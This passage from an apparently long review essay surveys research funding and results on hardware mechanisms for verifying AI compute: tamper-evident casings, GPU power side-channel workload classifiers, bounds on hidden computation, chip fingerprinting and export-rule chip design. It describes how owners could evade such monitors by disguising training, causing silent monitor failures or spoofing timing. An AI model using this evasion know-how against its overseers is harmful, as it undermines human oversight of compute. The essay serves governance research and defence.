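The difficulty of a tamper-evident casing depends partly on how much hardware it encloses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers casings around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several boards or a whole rack. A casing around a rack would keep the connections between its chips inside, but a technician might have to open it whenever one chip failed. In June 2025, about half a year after the grant recommendations, the paper still listed a tamper-evident casing for AI hardware and a secure processor as future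 projects.

A web search found no new hardware paper from Immler's group since the start of 2025, though it could easily have missed one in the IEEE or IACR collections. The group may also have had few people to spare for a 12-month project. Immler's site lists two doctoral students, who both started in autumn 2023 and would already have had other work, and according to his university profile he isn't accepting new students.

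Kulp's known papers from 2025 are of a different kind. Besides the workshop's agenda paper, he contributed to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. Baker designed the study, interviewed experts and wrote most of the text. Kulp worked on the hardware mechanisms and on ways to protect confidential information, while Oliver Marks covered methods such as estimating a chip's computation from analogue measurements. The working paper applies technical expertise to policy and presents no new device or measurement. Kulp also worked at RAND at the time, so there is no good reason to credit the paper to the Oregon State grant.

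Researchers outside these grants have tested tamper detection in conditions closer to those of a data centre. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier team had shown that radio waves could detect tampering in a running server of standard rack size. That work would be a useful starting point for anyone trying to protect a GPU server.

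### The missing California project

The University of Southern California was due $512,000, the largest academic award. SFF does not name the professor or the project, and a search turned up no paper or announcement that identifies the laboratory.

This could mean that the grant fell through, that the work is unfinished, or that the group published without mentioning the funder. Hardware-security papers from the university cannot settle the question alone, because the university is large enough to produce them without SFF's money.

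### What the companies have made public

TamperSec was due to receive $461,000. In a hiring notice on LessWrong, jonathan h describes its product as a secure physical enclosure for AI hardware, meant to stop attackers from stealing models or disabling governance mechanisms by modifying the chip. The company was looking for an electronic engineer, an embedded-systems engineer and someone to develop the business. The work included designing and prototyping sensor layers that detect tampering, so at least part of the hardware was still in development when the notice appeared.

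In comments on LessWrong, jonathan h also argues that existing focused ion beam machines, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits, can make changes as small as about 7 nanometres. That would be fine enough for an H100. This explains why someone might want a casing that keeps attackers away from the chip altogether, but it isn't evidence that TamperSec's casing would do so. A search found no paper or prototype report that tests the casing.

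The company may have shown its results privately, since SFF let grantees keep the design of tamper-evident parts confidential and recommended more money for the company in 2026. Such secrecy is common in the field. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* attributes the small number of scientific papers on tamper detection partly to company secrets and sensitive uses. The funders may therefore know much more than other researchers about whether the casing works.

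Earendil was due $1,342,000, about a third of the round, for two projects, one on security layers and one on infrastructure for standards. No report or prototype from either has surfaced. Amodo Design, which was due slightly less, has worked on test equipment for other researchers.

### A talk that thanks SFF

One hardware experiment was done with acknowledged support from SFF. In August 2025, Mehmet Sencan spoke at the security conference BSides Las Vegas about a device that destroys a GPU if someone tampers with it. His speaker profile lists a background in applied physics and medical sensors but no employer.

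Sencan argued that a small commercial explosive charge would be cheaper than nanothermite and had a long record of reliable use. According to BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), he worked with licensed specialists and used an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU.

Of eight trials with different arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three left it intact or had little clear effect. Sencan concluded that the method can destroy a GPU reliably if the arrangement is right, but each arrangement was tested only once, which is too few trials to establish reliability. He also called the method suitable for immediate deployment, although he listed safe containment and certification as future work.

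The trials tested only the response to tampering. A working system would also need a sensor to detect the tampering. A false alarm might endanger someone nearby as well as ruin the owner's GPU.

The talk reported measurements from a prototype, but there is no sign of a refereed paper. Sencan thanked SFF, the Good Forever Foundation and the flexHEG community, but did not say which grant he meant. It could have been part of the flexHEG round or separate support, and no public source connects him to Earendil. His acknowledgement is better evidence that SFF's money supported a hardware experiment than anything in the preprint from Worcester and Amherst.

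### The smallest awards and Longview's grantees

Mila was due $29,000 and the Center for AI Safety $22,000. Monfared and colleagues credit the flexHEG memo to Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder, but it came out before the grant round. The Center for AI Safety had also held its workshop before SFF made its recommendations. Its $22,000 might have helped the participants finish their agenda paper the following year, but only the timing suggests this.

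Longview hasn't named its grantees, so the most practical way to find their work would be to look for papers whose acknowledgments mention Longview. That would miss any confidential work, and papers from grants made in late 2025 might not appear until 2027 because experiments and peer review take so long.

The table shows what is publicly known about each recipient except Amodo Design, whose main contribution is equipment. The amounts are SFF's recommendations.

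| Recipient | Amount | Output | Level of review | Tie to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | GPU telemetry tests by Monfared and colleagues | Preprint; acceptance by a refereed venue unknown | Likely |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | None identified | – | Unknown |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | No new hardware paper identified; Kulp contributed to the working paper by Baker and colleagues | Working paper on policy | Immler's group is the likely recipient; tie to the paper unknown |
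| TamperSec | $461,000 | Product description and hiring notice; no test results identified | None | Company named by SFF; work under the grant unknown |
| Earendil, two projects | $1,342,000 | None identified | – | Unknown |
| Mila | $29,000 | None identified | – | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Possibly the agenda paper by O'Gara and colleagues | Workshop, then a journal version | Unknown |
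| Mehmet Sencan | Unknown | Eight trials of a device that destroys a GPU | Conference talk; no refereed paper identified | Thanks SFF but doesn't name the grant |
| Longview's grantees | Unpublished | None identified | – | Recipients unknown |

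## Fellowships and shared test equipment as a second route into the field

Funders can lend a laboratory to capable people who don't have one and provide a supervisor who knows which measurements would matter to AI governance. This avoids having to persuade an established professor, who already has a laboratory, to change her research programme. The MATS and Pivotal fellowships have tried this approach, and Amodo Design has supplied some of the equipment. Fellows from the two programmes wrote or co-wrote four papers with new measurements in 2026.

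### The Side Channel Cloud

Amodo Design, the company with the largest recommendation in the flexHEG round, runs the Side Channel Cloud, a platform of GPUs fitted with measuring instruments for AI security research. The published experiments used an Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. A Rogowski probe on the GPU's power supply senses the magnetic field of the changing current, and an oscilloscope records the signal. The probe is a coil that clips around a cable, so researchers don't have to cut a wire or open the GPU.

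MATS describes a similar arrangement in which researchers use one programming notebook to run the AI model and read the sensors. A newcomer working alone would have to buy the GPU and the instruments, then spend weeks getting them to work together.

Fellows supervised by Gabriel Kulp at MATS have access to the platform, and at least one Pivotal fellow has used Amodo's H200. It is unclear what Amodo charges, whether it accepts researchers from outside these programmes, or whether money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) paid for the platform.

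Amodo also runs its own verification experiments. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the company's blog, describes a way for an inspector to check that a machine has kept no hidden data. The method resembles Monfared and colleagues' memory test, but aims to fill nearly all of the machine's memory, including its disks, with numbers. A machine that had kept other data would have to recompute the numbers it had no room for, and would answer too late.

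Amodo used tests on an H200 machine to estimate, in a post, that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping disks could take more than 24 hours because they are much slower to write to. Amodo has since corrected the post because the original calculation left out part of a security requirement, a kind of mistake that referees sometimes catch before publication.

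### What MATS asks of newcomers

Kulp's current MATS projects look for information entering or leaving data-centre equipment in unexpected ways. According to MATS's *ISL*, the equipment includes network switches, power supplies and chillers as well as GPUs. Applicants need some research experience and at least two years of undergraduate courses in a technical subject. They also need one of several specialisms, including hardware security, experimental physics, data-centre management and cryptography.

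According to what appears to be an older description of the projects, applicants didn't need hardware experience, but they did need to have trained or fine-tuned a language model and to understand voltage, current and transistors. These requirements are much less demanding than those a hardware-security laboratory would set for a new researcher, and they open the work to machine-learning people who have never used an oscilloscope.

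Fellows work largely independently, with only half an hour of individual supervision a week. They choose a project with the mentor and agree on a hypothesis and test plan before starting, and MATS encourages them to drop a failing idea quickly. Earlier projects included one on how much a model's internal routing reveals about the text it is processing and one on keeping records for verification without leaking data.

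### Recognising training from the current

A GPU's owner can forge its usage counters, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an inspector could instead use a probe on the power cable to distinguish training a model, using a finished one (inference), and computing unrelated to AI.

Their main dataset has 930 five-second recordings from one H200 GPU at Amodo. They ran 17 open models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, for inference and three kinds of training. They recorded each combination of model and task ten times, for a total of 680 recordings. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting and an idle GPU.

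The method works because training has phases that inference lacks. In both, the model processes data, but in training the GPU then works out how each parameter contributed to the error and updates the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the GPU's memory speed to limit this update, leaving the processing cores less busy. The update shows up in the current as a brief dip with a distinctive mix of frequencies.

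They used two random forests, each a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The first separates AI work from everything else, and the second separates training from inference. The forests use 30 measurements of each recording, mostly of how the signal's power is spread across frequencies. None of the measurements depends on the absolute size of the current.

The classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't seen before. Always guessing "training", the most common class, would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to about 38,000, so a regulator might be able to use much cheaper recorders than theirs.

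An error rate of 3% is still high for continuous monitoring. There are 17,280 five-second periods in a day, so monitoring one GPU would produce about 520 wrong answers daily if errors continued at that rate. An inspector could reduce the number by combining successive recordings, but this would help less if the same workload kept causing the same mistake.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. All four disguises slowed the training, by between 28% and 69% in the examples they report. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest one. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They designed the rule after identifying that disguise, so the figure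 is less informative about unforeseen disguises.

The inference recordings also contain only prefill-type work, which is the first of two stages in answering a chatbot question. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt. In the second stage, decode, it generates the answer piece by piece.

### Checking a declaration without examples of cheating

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. The owner declares what the GPU will run, and the inspector records the GPU's supply current while it runs that work. Afterwards, the inspector monitors the current and flags anything that looks different from the recording. Someone trying to cheat would have to imitate the declared work closely, which should be harder than avoiding the usual signs of training.

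He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a recording as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. He trained it on recordings of prefill, decode and an idle GPU, and set the alarm threshold using separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor examined overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows crossed the threshold.

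The data contained 23.4 hours of current measurements from an H200 GPU at Amodo. The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the GPU was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle.

In a test closer to real monitoring, Kimpson hid short episodes of training inside permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. That total includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. He used only one of the five disguises in these episodes.

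The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The GPU was idle for nearly all that time and generated text for only about 28 minutes. No false alarm occurred in those 28 minutes, but the test was so short that the result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even the idle rate of one false alarm every 8.35 hours would be a problem at scale, because monitoring 10,000 idle GPUs would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour.

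Kimpson's most useful finding for a regulator concerns errors in the inspector's own recordings. If they leave out idling, for example, the monitor can sound an alarm almost the whole time the GPU is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the inspector will notice it. But if the inspector leaves idling out of the examples and still uses it to set the threshold, the threshold rises too far. In that case, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. An owner who secretly trains a model during the recording can cause the same silent failure.

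The inspector therefore has to control the recording sessions and test the monitor with known training from time to time. Kimpson found that testing with ordinary training can expose some silent failures but not all, because the monitor may still detect ordinary training after it has stopped detecting a disguised run. The recordings should also cover several days, because in a small check, a reference made from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

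An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during non-AI work that Kimpson had not declared, and it can't distinguish such work from training. The monitor suits an agreement that requires owners to declare everything, but a company that runs thousands of customers' jobs would find that hard. Kimpson tested one small model of 168 million parameters and didn't study how the number of recordings would grow with a longer declaration.

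He also tried the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The one trained with disguised examples labelled every window of his permitted prefill as training, even though prefill was the kind of inference it had been trained to recognise. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed every window of one disguised run. Kimpson's model was much smaller and his recording equipment had different settings, so these results don't refute the 97% figure, but they suggest that accuracy on 17 models in one dataset does little to predict accuracy on the next model an inspector will meet.

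### How much work a power meter can miss

Both studies try to identify what kind of work a GPU is doing. A reporting threshold for large training runs also requires somebody to establish how much computation a run used. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out.

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the numbers being multiplied, their format, where the chip stores them, and its voltage, all of which the owner controls. This makes it hard to infer a limit on total work from total energy, because a few operations that each use a lot of energy can draw exactly as much power as many that each use little.

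Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a fraction, β, of what the machine could do at full speed in the format of the declared work. If energy were the only constraint, the limit would be

β = *h*(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) / *r*<sub>hidden</sub> + Δ*E* / (*r*<sub>hidden</sub>*C*)

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and *C* is the machine's total capacity over the period. The declared work could use anywhere from *r*<sub>low</sub> to *r*<sub>high</sub> of energy per operation, and *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about energy spent on other things, such as cooling and idling. Hidden work must also fit within the machine's spare capacity, so the final bound is the smaller of the two limits.

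Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declared work uses half the machine's capacity and between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation. If a hidden operation uses 1 unit and all other energy use is known exactly, β is 0.5 × 0.5 / 1, or 0.25. The owner could use a quarter of the machine's capacity for hidden work without producing a suspicious meter reading.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs gave a worst-case β of 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This bound combines the worst value for each unknown, which may be impossible in a real schedule. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 without using more energy than honest work, so the weakness isn't only due to cautious assumptions.

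β falls to 0.059 if the inspector can rerun the declared work under the conditions observed on the owner's machine, with the tightest of the restrictions considered. In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that would still leave room for about 590 GPUs' worth of hidden work. The calculation also assumes a perfect meter and that the declared work really ran. The inspector would have to establish separately that it ran.

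This partly negative result is valuable for anyone drafting a treaty. Baker and Kulp's 2025 working paper had proposed sensors outside the chip as one layer of verification. The new measurements quantify what a power sensor could contribute, which is disappointingly little unless inspectors can also rerun the work.

### Identifying a chip without its keys

Location verification fails if an owner can extract a chip's private key and use it on a decoy, and Nvidia doesn't claim that its protections withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) therefore proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences from manufacturing, which are harder to copy to another chip than a key is.

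A GPU's fingerprint comes from the order in which its computing units succeed in increasing a shared counter, which differs slightly from one GPU to the next. A random seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Before selling a GPU, someone would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A server could later send one of those seeds, compare the GPU's answer with the record, and time the response. Using a new seed each time stops the owner from replaying an old answer.

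Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the GPU correctly 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, which their abstract reports as "up to 100%".

At that scale, 100% means the method always picked the right GPU out of 24, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 98.5%. A regulator would need to pick one out of hundreds of thousands, with many more close matches. The test also used only GPUs that were already in the record. An owner using a decoy might use a GPU that isn't in the record, and the server would have to reject it instead of choosing the nearest match.

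Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner made it 1% faster, the signal would have about 29 milliseconds more to travel, so the chip could be about 2,900 kilometres further away along the cable. That is far outside the margin Longview was willing to accept. Tee and Happel acknowledge the danger and leave it for future work, along with the question of whether a fingerprint survives changes in temperature, transport and years of use.

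### Who wrote the papers and who checked them

| Paper | Authors' affiliations | GPUs | Level of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Pivotal Research; Intelligence Security Laboratories | One H200 at Amodo | Preprint |
| Kimpson | University of Melbourne (mathematics and statistics) and MATS | One H200 at Amodo | Preprint |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Melbourne and MATS; Oxford (engineering science); MATS | A100s | Preprint |
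| Tee and Happel | Pivotal Research; TamperSec | 24 rented H200s | Workshop paper, ICML 2026 |

No author lists an affiliation with a university hardware-security group. Kulp comes closest, since he co-wrote the paper from the August 2024 workshop with academics from the field. Happel works for TamperSec, Kimpson is in a mathematics department, and Baker came to the subject through policy research at RAND. The papers give no background for Gargiulo, Tee or Graham beyond their fellowships.

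Two of the papers have a visible link to recipients in SFF's flexHEG round besides Amodo's role as host, or in place of it, but neither link shows that a grant paid for the research. TamperSec was one of those recipients, yet the fingerprinting paper thanks only the Pivotal team and its funders. It also has nothing to do with the company's casing. Gargiulo and Kulp thank Amodo for the GPU and Pivotal for support. (MATS counts theirs among its own fellows' projects, so the two programmes' records overlap.)

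### Fast results, small samples

The fellowships produced measurements quickly. Kimpson's preprint on declared workloads is dated November 2026, two months after Gargiulo and Kulp's. In that time he adapted their method, recorded longer sessions and showed where their classifiers failed. Shared equipment and published data made this much easier. Without the shared equipment, a professor who wanted to repeat the experiment would first have had to buy and wire up an H200.

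The experiments were probably cheap, although neither the fellows' stipends nor Amodo's charges are public. Tee and Happel's main test took about 23 minutes of GPU time, in 480 runs of 2.9 seconds each. Even if development took a hundred times as long, renting the GPUs would have cost little compared with a university grant.

But the low cost comes partly from testing very little hardware. Two papers depend on one H200 each, possibly the same one, so nobody knows how well the results would hold on a second card. Neither experiment covers real clusters, where thousands of GPUs share power supplies and exchange data. More equipment could fix this fairly easily, and it would be a good use of grant money because the methods and code already exist.

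The work has had only light review, which is a less clear-cut weakness. The researchers have released their recordings or code, which would help at a conference such as USENIX Security, and they are open about what they didn't test. Hardware-security referees would probably ask for a test against an opponent who studies the detector and adapts to it. Kimpson didn't run one, and Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four fixed disguises. Until someone paid to beat these methods has tried and failed, the detection rates show only how well they work against the researchers' own attempts at cheating.

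Something other than its subject keeps such work out of the leading venues. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* reports that a study co-led by Jun Han of the Korean university KAIST won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS 2026, one of the main computer-security conferences. Han's team worked out the design of AI models from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. Gargiulo and Kulp cite the study and use closely related physics for a different purpose. Han's team treats the emissions as a leak to stop, while an inspector would want to keep them.

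Hardware-security academics could improve this work without giving up their own research. Tee and Happel, for instance, developed their fingerprint by trial and error, without understanding in detail why it works. Someone who knows GPU architecture could help establish whether an owner could predict the result or compute it faster. Such a person might agree more readily to half an hour a week than to a 12-month project in their laboratory.

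Shared equipment also steers newcomers towards questions they can study without damaging the hardware. A remote user can measure current repeatedly, but she can't drill into a casing, heat a chip until it fails or rewire its circuits. Work on anti-tamper hardware, which Reuel and colleagues recommend only to hardware engineers, still requires a laboratory where researchers are allowed to destroy what they test.

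## Why most of the efforts produced policy papers

Most of the reports and workshops led to agendas or recommendations, while the fellowships and probably one grant led to measurements. This difference has seven plausible explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The authors lacked hardware expertise | Teams with hardware specialists produce hardware results and other teams don't |
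| Organisers got what they asked for | The kind of output matches the request |
| Funders want quick retrofits, but referees reward novelty | Grantees build working devices that conferences turn down |
| Closed firmware and costly GPUs block experiments | Only groups with a chipmaker's help or a large budget get results |
| The grants were too small or too short | Larger and longer grants produce more |
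| It is too early to judge | Refereed papers from the 2024 grants appear by about 2027 |
| The dispute over on-chip controls puts academics off | Academics avoid the subject, and some give the dispute as their reason |

A hardware result here means a new measurement, security test, or design that someone has built or modelled, whether or not it has passed peer review.

### Who wrote the papers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the clearest case that the field lacks expertise. Ansari, who works in a school of computing and engineering at the University of Chester, argues that policy researchers, legal scholars and political scientists wrote almost all of the governance literature on hardware mechanisms without engaging with the technical details. He adds that computer engineers rarely write about governance.

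People trying to build the field also say it is short of staff. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the appeal that followed the Berkeley workshop, describes a young research community that lacks talent, funding and coordination. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, blames the lack of a shared vision as well as of people. Onni Aarne, who worked on the CNAS and flexHEG reports, ended a talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, by inviting anyone who could help with the technology or its standards to email him. These people were all recruiting, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage, but they also knew how hard it was to fill a post.

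*Position* (2024), an earlier paper on technical talent in AI governance, called for more AI and machine-learning research to make regulation work, and for closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers. Someone who answered that call would probably know how to train a model but not how to attack a chip.

Ansari's main contribution is a list of 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. He uses "hardware-level" broadly enough to include cloud companies' billing records and export controls. He rates each mechanism on a four-point scale, and some get more than one rating because they have several versions.

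| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches |
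| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Several governments jointly authorising each training run |

He then considers which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two countries, a treaty with an inspection body, and voluntary action by companies. Domestic regulators could mostly use existing mechanisms. For a treaty, he names six core mechanisms, four of which still require R&D: counting operations on the chip, proof of training, flexHEG and off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which could start now, and controls on chipmaking equipment, some of which are in force.

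Ansari also worries about time. He uses the CNAS report's estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the new features. If work had started in 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034. He thinks governments could lose their hold over chip manufacturing by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

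The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. The conclusions differ partly because one of its schemes adds special-purpose devices to existing data centres, which avoids the wait for new chips.

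Ansari based his ratings on his own reading of the literature, without polling experts or running tests, as he acknowledges. At least one of his reasons no longer holds. He rated workload attestation as requiring R&D partly because Nvidia's protected mode didn't cover several GPUs working together, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a version that does. (That still falls well short of attesting a training run on thousands of chips.)

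Ansari's engineering knowledge is more useful when he examines a particular design. The proposal to spread small security blocks through a chip as off-switches would use 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each. The total would be at most 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough for a block that must also resist side-channel attacks and deliberate voltage faults. He bases this on what such protection requires in smart cards and payment terminals, a comparison that a political scientist would be unlikely to make.

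But he didn't design or simulate a block to find out. Although he is the kind of person whose absence he regrets, his paper is also an agenda paper by the standard used here.

The same is true of the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which had six hardware-security academics among its ten authors. The fellows who measured GPU currents and fingerprints mostly came from outside hardware security. If a lack of expertise alone explained the policy papers, we would expect the opposite result in both cases. Ansari could fairly reply that the academics gave the workshop a few days, while Kulp's trainees had a supervisor who understood the equipment. Expertise also matters more for some projects than for others. A mathematician can analyse the current from a GPU that someone else has wired up, but probably can't design a casing that resists drilling.

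### What the organisers asked for

The efforts usually produced what they were set up to produce. The August 2024 workshop was meant to explore mechanisms and research questions, and its participants wrote a paper about them. CNAS and RAND set out to advise policymakers, so they wrote policy reports. MATS required its fellows to agree on a hypothesis and a test plan, and they produced measurements.

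Even some of the appeals for hardware experts were invitations to do policy work. In *Expert in AI hardware*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it is very enthusiastic about altruistic people with this expertise moving into AI governance and policy. It expects the field may later need fewer people to devise governance regimes and more to work out the details of specific policies. A chip engineer who followed this advice would count as a successful recruit but might do no more laboratory work.

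In the grant rounds, the output matches the funders' requests less closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked for documented prototypes or design reports, yet most recipients have no identifiable public output. Longview Philanthropy strongly preferred applicants who would release their results as open source, but peer review wasn't among its criteria. These requests help explain why grantees might not write for conferences, but not why so few prototypes are visible.

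This explanation is partly circular, because people who want a policy paper naturally ask for one. It also leaves open why the organisers wanted policy papers. One likely reason is that officials were already writing rules for AI chips and needed advice within months. Another is that nobody can test a tamper-evident casing in a two-day meeting. The explanation is still useful because organisers can easily change what they ask for, and few other things. For instance, they could ask three teams to agree by the end of a workshop to attack the same GPU, if someone supplied it.

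### Retrofits and novelty

Funders worried about rapid progress in AI want equipment that can be added to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* states this requirement most strictly. The equipment should take weeks or months to deploy, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors (ideally less than 1%), and avoid unvalidated technology. It should also be buildable, at least in principle, from parts already on sale.

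These requirements are sensible for an emergency, but they rule out much of what would make a hardware design new. The draft recommends ordinary parts because the design is meant for mass production. The design also has to stop a dishonest owner from sending data out of a monitored server by radio or through the power cable. The draft describes one possible defence, masking the signals with noise, as an easy project for electrical engineers, who could demonstrate it with little more than household electronics. A referee might well question whether such a result was new.

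Retrofits can still produce publishable research. Another question in the draft is whether a team of attackers could run undeclared work on monitored hardware and get useful results out. Their success rate would be a new finding even if every part were bought off the shelf. The GPU timing tests from Worcester and Amherst also used ordinary Nvidia chips.

No public evidence shows whether conferences turned down working retrofits, or whether a lack of novelty was the reason, because conferences don't publish their rejections and grantees haven't said where they submitted. TamperSec's casing could be useful engineering that isn't new enough for a conference, or the company may prefer to keep the design secret.

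### Closed firmware and expensive chips

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* is the best test of whether closed technology stops outsiders from studying AI chips. Six researchers at IBM and two at Ohio State University examined the protected mode of Nvidia's H100. They named three obstacles: Nvidia publishes few specifications, keeps most of the relevant software closed, and built the new protections on top of a complicated older system.

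The team worked around the obstacles by observing the parts of the system they could reach. Nvidia publishes the source code of some of its drivers, so the team added code to record what these drivers sent to the GPU's security processors. They observed closed software indirectly by loading modified libraries. They then compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents to work out what each processor did. To interpret one stream of messages, they extracted the codes for 1,588 commands from Nvidia's development kit.

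A talk at an Nvidia conference and the patents differed on which of the GPU's internal processors handled attestation. The team found evidence for the patents' account but couldn't establish the exact details. For Nvidia's closed programming software, they had to offer what they called reasoned speculation. They also had a server with eight H100s, but its protected mode worked with only one GPU at a time.

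Even so, they learned enough for a refereed paper at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. They found that encryption covered most of the data moving between the processor and the GPU but left some gaps, which they reported to Nvidia.

Closed technology hinders people who want to change a chip more than people who want to study one. Graviton, a system proposed in 2018, would have modified an Nvidia GPU to protect its users' data. Its designers could test it only by emulation because they couldn't alter the real GPU. Five years later, Nvidia described its own version, which it could build into the hardware. Academics who want to add a secure meter to an AI chip are now in much the same position as Graviton's designers.

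Researchers can't easily make their own chips. Princeton Engineering's *Open-source platform breaks a bottleneck for high-tech chip design* (2023) reports that modern chips have become prohibitively expensive for academics to design and test. David Wentzlaff, a Princeton computer engineer, says there that manufacturing used to be the expensive part, but the balance has shifted towards design and testing.

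GPUs are less of a problem than their price suggests, because the fellows could rent or share them for experiments that didn't damage them. Cost and secrecy therefore help explain why the measurements are of timing and power, while casings and secure meters have mostly been proposed rather than built.

### Research on the same chips for other readers

The IBM and Ohio State paper didn't come out of the recruitment effort, as far as its acknowledgements show. The only funding they list is from the US National Science Foundation, which partly supported the Ohio State authors. The team had a reason to do the work anyway, because cloud customers need to know whether Nvidia's protected mode keeps their data safe.

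Because of those customers, the team also knew what kind of attacker to assume. In the paper, the attacker controls the machine around the GPU, can watch and alter the traffic, and can remove the GPU from its slot, but can't open the chip package to probe the wiring inside. With the attacker specified, the team could check whether the protection held on each route that data takes. The open questions from the August 2024 workshop were much vaguer about the attacker.

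AI governance also has to allow for an owner who opens some chips or switches the machine off. The paper leaves both out of scope, the second because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a system will stay available. A shutdown interrupts service for a cloud customer, but an inspector would have to decide whether a chip that has stopped responding is broken or hidden. Research written for cloud customers can save governance researchers a lot of work, but they would still need to address opened chips and shutdowns.

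A second paper, *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025), is directly about policy and studies the US export rules as a chip design problem. The rules limit a chip's total processing performance, its performance relative to its size, and how fast it can exchange data. Ning and Wentzlaff looked for designs that comply with these limits and still run language models well. Architects can compare such designs using models of chips, without manufacturing any.

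The best compliant designs processed prompts 4% faster and generated text 27% faster than a restricted chip. A chipmaker can therefore obey the rules and still make a chip that outperforms a restricted one on some AI work, which is roughly what officials had feared since Nvidia introduced the A800.

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested possible improvements to the rules. Two chips with the same theoretical speed can run a language model at very different speeds, for example because one has slower memory. A rule based only on theoretical speed will then permit some chips that are good at AI and restrict others that aren't. Combining theoretical speed with limits on the chip's architecture made the spread in actual performance up to 42.4 times narrower. They also showed how a rule could allow gaming chips whose design makes them poor at AI.

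This partly answers a question on the list by Reuel and colleagues, who asked which properties show that a chip is suited to AI. It isn't clear whether Ning and Wentzlaff had seen the list or who funded them. Their paper appeared at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture, whose referees evidently didn't object to the policy subject. The paper was useful to chip designers because a company has to know how to design for the rules whether or not it likes them.

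Both papers had a clear baseline and a new result that mattered to readers with no interest in AI treaties. Many of the governance questions could meet the same standard with some rewriting. Neither paper appeared at a conference devoted to hardware security, so a search of only those conferences will miss some useful work.

### Money and time

In the public record so far, larger grants have not produced more than smaller ones, so a lack of money alone probably doesn't explain the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended much less for Worcester and Amherst, where researchers published the round's most substantial measurements, than for the University of Southern California or Earendil, which have no identifiable results. The fellowship experiments were probably cheap too.

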